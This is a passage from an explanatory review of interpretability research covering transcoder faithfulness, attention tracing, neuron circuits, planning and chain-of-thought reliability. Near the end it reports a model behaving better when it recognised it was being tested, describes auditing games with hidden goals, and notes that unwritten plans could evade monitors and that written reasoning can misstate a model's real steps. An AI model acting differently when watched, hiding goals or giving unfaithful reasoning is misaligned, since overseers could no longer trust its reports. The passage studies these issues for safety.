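A PLT has to reproduce each layer's output from that layer's own input, which limits how far it can depart from the model's method. A CLT has more freedom because its early features can write the outputs of much later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., ICML 2026) argues that training encourages CLTs to use this freedom to skip some of the model's steps.

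The researchers built a two-layer model by hand to calculate (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true, and the inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a is true and b is false, $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. The second layer combines the results:

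$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If both XORs are true, the sum inside the brackets is 2 − 1, so $i$ is 1. Otherwise, $i$ is 0.

A PLT learned the two steps. With enough sparsity pressure, a CLT learned a lookup table instead. It reproduced both layers perfectly using eight working features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly.

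The sparsity penalty helps explain why. It depends on the length of all a feature's decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes a vector of length $r$ to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \dots + r^2} = r\sqrt{N}$$

Ignoring the tanh, the penalty for a feature that writes to nine layers is therefore three times that for a feature that writes to one, whereas nine separate features would incur nine times the penalty. The tanh widens the difference because it caps the penalty for any one feature at $\lambda$, however many layers it writes to. TopK has no such penalty, regardless of how many decoders a feature has.

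### Does this happen in real models?

Lange and colleagues found signs of the same bias in GPT-2 Small. The first layer of their CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while a PLT trained in a similar way had roughly equal numbers throughout. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contribution to the most likely output came from features in the first two layers, whereas in PLT graphs it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

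Other CLTs don't have such a strong skew. In an appendix to the August report, the Google DeepMind team says the number of active features generally rose through the model and then fell sharply in the last few layers. The Qwen CLT trained by Zhuo and colleagues used the most features in the middle, though it used almost 14 in layer 3, a layer that is easy to reproduce, and fewer than one on average in the last layer. Some skew is also expected if a CLT merges repeated features as intended, so these counts can't show that it is skipping steps.

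Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any of the model's neurons, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful.

The most concrete case is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, this prediction came from features that promote any form of "sell" and features for lists of present-tense verbs. The list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made Gemma predict "selling" instead, and steering had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

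The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb features. Its "sell" features connected mainly to features in the first two layers, many of which only identified tokens. The PLT graph suggests that Gemma uses general grammar with a little memorisation, while the CLT graph suggests that it has just memorised the text.

Lange and colleagues accept that they can't prove which graph is right, since nobody knows the true circuit. Gemma might in fact look the phrase up, in which case the PLT graph shows intermediate steps that don't happen. But the steering results are evidence against dismissing the verb features altogether. One commenter on an online version objected that the case shows only that this CLT missed one feature. The researchers replied that the sparsity penalty makes such omissions likely, and that they were working on more cases.

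Another commenter questioned what faithfulness should mean, and cared about it only where a circuit leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers want a stricter standard, because two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer to every problem. The toy model suggests the stricter standard has practical value. Erasing the first layer's results before they reach the second layer breaks the original model, but the CLT's graph gives no reason to expect this, since it has no second step.

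The researchers' preferred fix is to penalise each decoder vector separately, so that writing to $N$ layers incurs $N$ times the penalty. They hadn't tried it, but a commenter who had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 this way saw little change in how active features were spread across layers, and found the penalty harder to tune. This is one informal report without figures, so it doesn't rule the idea out.

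Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five, an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, which would save a great deal of memory. But features could still skip steps within those five layers.

Lange and colleagues recommend checking an individual graph by blocking the connection between the relevant layers in the original model. The behaviour should continue if the layers are only repeating a feature, but stop if a later layer is turning the earlier result into something new. They report no such test for the licence prompt.

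## What did the report ask researchers to do next, and what has been answered?

Lindsey and colleagues say that much research on language models began with observing models from the outside, as did much of biology, including classical genetics and the theory of evolution. Just by studying what models do, researchers discovered many of their strangest behaviours, including written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Looking inside a model helps when its behaviour leaves a question open, such as whether it really plans or only appears to.

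A linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for one concept in a model's activations, can only test for what the researcher chose to look for. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs don't need a concept chosen in advance, so they can suggest new hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues think the field's "microscopes", though imperfect, can already answer many important questions. They want researchers to spend more time using them to learn about models, and to let that experience guide the next improvements.

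The report's open questions fall into six groups:

- Alternatives to attribution graphs: tracing outputs back to training examples, reading written reasoning in bulk, running many linear probes automatically, observing behaviour on well-chosen prompts, and having AI agents propose and test explanations
- Mechanisms: how models keep track of which facts belong to which person or thing, use long texts, store knowledge, learn from a prompt, form plans and choose between competing methods
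- Attribution graphs: whether they can cover long texts, explain attention, combine many prompts, show what prevented a different answer or explain something other than the next token, and whether software can analyse them
- Transcoders: why cross-layer connections help, how many a CLT needs, and whether researchers could do without transcoders
- Measuring understanding: which tasks would show that a method has taught researchers something true about a model
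- Written reasoning: when a model's written steps reflect how it reached its answer

### What frozen attention hides

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from "Sally" in the prompt to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it selected that word. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise connects the letter B in the question to the answer "B" without showing how the model identified B as the correct answer.

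A week before the August report, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to fill this gap. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which decides separately how much to draw on each earlier token. A head does this by scoring how well the current position (the query) matches an earlier one (the key):

$$\text{score} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$$

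Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and $W_{QK}$ comes from the head's weights. Each vector is roughly a sum of features, so the score splits into contributions from pairs of features. If the query feature has activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, and the key feature has activation $a_j$ and direction $v_j$, the pair contributes $a_i a_j\, v_i^\top W_{QK} v_j$. The largest contributions show which pairs of features made the head attend to that position.

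The researchers also had to work out which heads carried each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The drawback is that the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an edge may describe little beyond the one prompt.

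In the Aunt Sally example, the researchers found two stages. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the title before the name, "Aunt", and mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to aunts' and uncles' names in particular, which leads them back to "Sally". When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from what these heads could match, Haiku predicted generic aunts' names instead. This required changing 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, probably because other heads normally compensate.

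In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Error nodes hid most of how Haiku identified 1945 as correct.

Another example went against the researchers' expectations. In Haiku, one set of heads responds when a colour and a fruit fit together, and another responds when they clash. Asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku seemed to use these heads rather than first recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

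The method explains each attention score separately, but positions compete for a head's attention. Finding out why a head did not attend to a position still takes manual inspection. The method therefore only partly answers the report's question about what prevents a model from giving a different answer.

These experiments used a closed model. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced public graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* credits the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which trained sparse replacements for both the attention layers and the MLPs. Clicking an attention node shows the features that made it connect two positions.

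Researchers can also change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes GPT-2 attend to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of an edge in graphs of the altered model took, on average, 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. But a graph of the altered model is not direct evidence about the original model.

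*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) examines the report's question about how models track which facts belong together. It identifies the part of the query and key vectors that holds this "binding" information and measures how much of each attention score remains unexplained.

### Tracing neurons instead of features

Researchers developed transcoders because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output vector, in which the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. The paper also uses a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, which freezes attention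 and other nonlinear steps much as attribution graphs do. This closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

The main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". The researchers chose the most influential neurons using 300 pairs of sentences per task. On 40 new pairs, they kept those neurons and set all the others to their average activations. They scored the result as

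$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right verb form, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $\emptyset$ is the model with every neuron averaged out. If these preferences were 5, 4.6 and 1, for example, the circuit would score 3.6/4 = 0.9. About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. This measures whether the circuit gives the same answers, which is a weaker standard than mechanistic faithfulness.

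Neurons are part of the model itself, so these circuits have no reconstruction errors, but they are still hard to read. For the Dallas question, the software found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

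Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron. In 13 open transcoders, such features made up around half of the active features in later layers. They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With a million features in each transcoder, only about 22,000 appeared in both. That is close to the number of neurons in the original layer, which is 20,480 if positive and negative activations count separately. Many of the other features may therefore depend on the random starting weights.

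Their results also bear on whether models add using lookup tables or by representing numbers on a helix. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons with periodic patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. So at least some features in addition graphs are part of a periodic mechanism.

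Transcoders still have advantages. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases and found that the best transcoder feature was active on its phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Transcoder features also stay clearer over their whole range of activation, while neurons are easy to interpret only when strongly active. The study covers models of up to 27 billion parameters, but it provides less evidence about CLTs because it mostly tests PLTs.

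OpenAI has tried another option on the report's list, training a model with sparse weights from the start. The model writes only Python code. Lin and colleagues released a tool for exploring it, but warned that the work was not yet fully validated.

### Letting software read the graph

Birardi and Paulo (2025) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph. Their software measures how each feature responds to four or five related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" for a graph about Dallas. It names a feature "Texas" if the feature always responds to that word, and names a later feature "say Austin" if it is active just before "Austin". It then groups features that have the same role and name.

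To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed those for one answer and amplified those for another. They ran 44,596 interventions and counted how often the model (Gemma 2 2B) switched to the intended answer. As a control, they steered equal numbers of randomly chosen features from the same layers.

| Task | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
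| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These figures use the best of several steering settings for each pair, for both random and labelled features. In a separate test with Austin as the target, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states, and the groups labelled by people succeeded for 38.

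In three of the four tasks, steering the random control features suppressed the original answer more than steering the labelled ones did. Suppressing an answer is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, and producing a specific new answer is a much better test. The study covers only two-step factual questions in one model, and Birardi and Paulo had no other automatic grouping method to compare theirs with.

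*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates more of the process for neurons. The software records which input tokens activate each neuron and which outputs the neuron promotes or suppresses. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects and has a language model describe each group. A second model then predicts the group's behaviour from the description alone.

On the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions of what activates each group scored about the same as an expert's, with average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779 respectively. The automatic descriptions of each group's effects on the output scored higher than the expert's (0.812 against 0.648). The comparison slightly favours the software because it could try 20 descriptions for each group and keep the best.

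When run from start to finish, the software also found groups of neurons that make an answer less likely. Switching off one that suppresses southern capitals raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. In another case, it found groups that affected whether Llama gave harmful medical advice. People still have to choose how many groups to make.

### Do models plan ahead?

The report asked when models form plans and how elaborate those plans can be. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Predicting a model's next words from its activations is not enough, because a model that always writes the same word would pass that test without planning.

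They traced circuits in five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct article is "an" because the word after it should be "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Its graphs contained "accountant" features that were active before it wrote the article. Turning such features off made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five corrected many errors, even in medium-sized models.

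Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead. In the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, Claude 3.5 Haiku selected "rabbit" as a rhyme before starting the line, then wrote the line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models first lines of couplets and steered them towards a different rhyme. The larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

To test whether the earlier words in the steered line led up to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered line and the original, then had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the earlier words in the steered line hadn't made that rhyme more likely. The models chose rhymes in advance but showed little sign of building lines around them. The 14-billion-parameter model did sometimes seem to plan short phrases, such as "in the night".

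Some plans don't lead to a single telltale word, so Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing hidden goals from a direction in the model's activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) develops this kind of graph for linear probes, which provides a method for addressing one of the report's questions about attribution graphs. A probe's score is $\theta^\top x_\ell$, where $\theta$ is the direction for a concept and $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The graph starts from this score instead of a logit and shows which features made the concept detectable.

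### Tests with a known answer

The report also asked how researchers could tell whether a method had improved their understanding. One proposal is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a secret and another team tries to uncover it. The secret could be a single word, a false fact or a complex hidden goal. Since the first team knows the answer, it can judge the second team's explanation. Lindsey and colleagues also suggest timing how long researchers using different tools take to correctly explain a strange behaviour. Unlike replacement scores, these times could show whether attribution graphs are worth the effort compared with simply prompting the model.

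Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved towards tests of this kind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it no longer aims to fully reverse-engineer models and now measures progress on "proxy tasks", which have objective results and a clear link to safety. Neel Nanda, who wrote the August report's open questions with Jack Lindsey, presented the change in a talk.

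The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The summary of *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) says this simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The team now recommends "method minimalism", which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes as trying prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's reasoning before more elaborate methods.

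The team also criticises its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and now believes it would have learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The August report's transcoder comparisons are open to a similar objection, since they rank designs by replacement score and sparsity. But the disappointing results concern sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders. The team also still finds sparse autoencoders useful for making unexpected discoveries, which is the report's main use for attribution graphs. One commenter objected that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, long before anyone knows how they will be used.

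### Can anyone trust written reasoning?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering. The report asks when this text affects the answer, and how to tell a model making up a justification from one that has made a mistake. It also lists models that follow a hint without admitting it, take invalid shortcuts in proofs, or reason sensibly and then switch to another answer at the last moment. Some reasoning may never appear in the text. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model able to plan without writing its plan down could pursue secret goals without alerting anyone monitoring it.

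Attribution graphs could help because they don't rely on what the model writes about itself. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each written step and trains a classifier to predict from the graph's structure whether the step is correct. The classifier could catch mistakes, but it doesn't settle the report's question about honesty, because a model can write a correct step that played no part in its answer.
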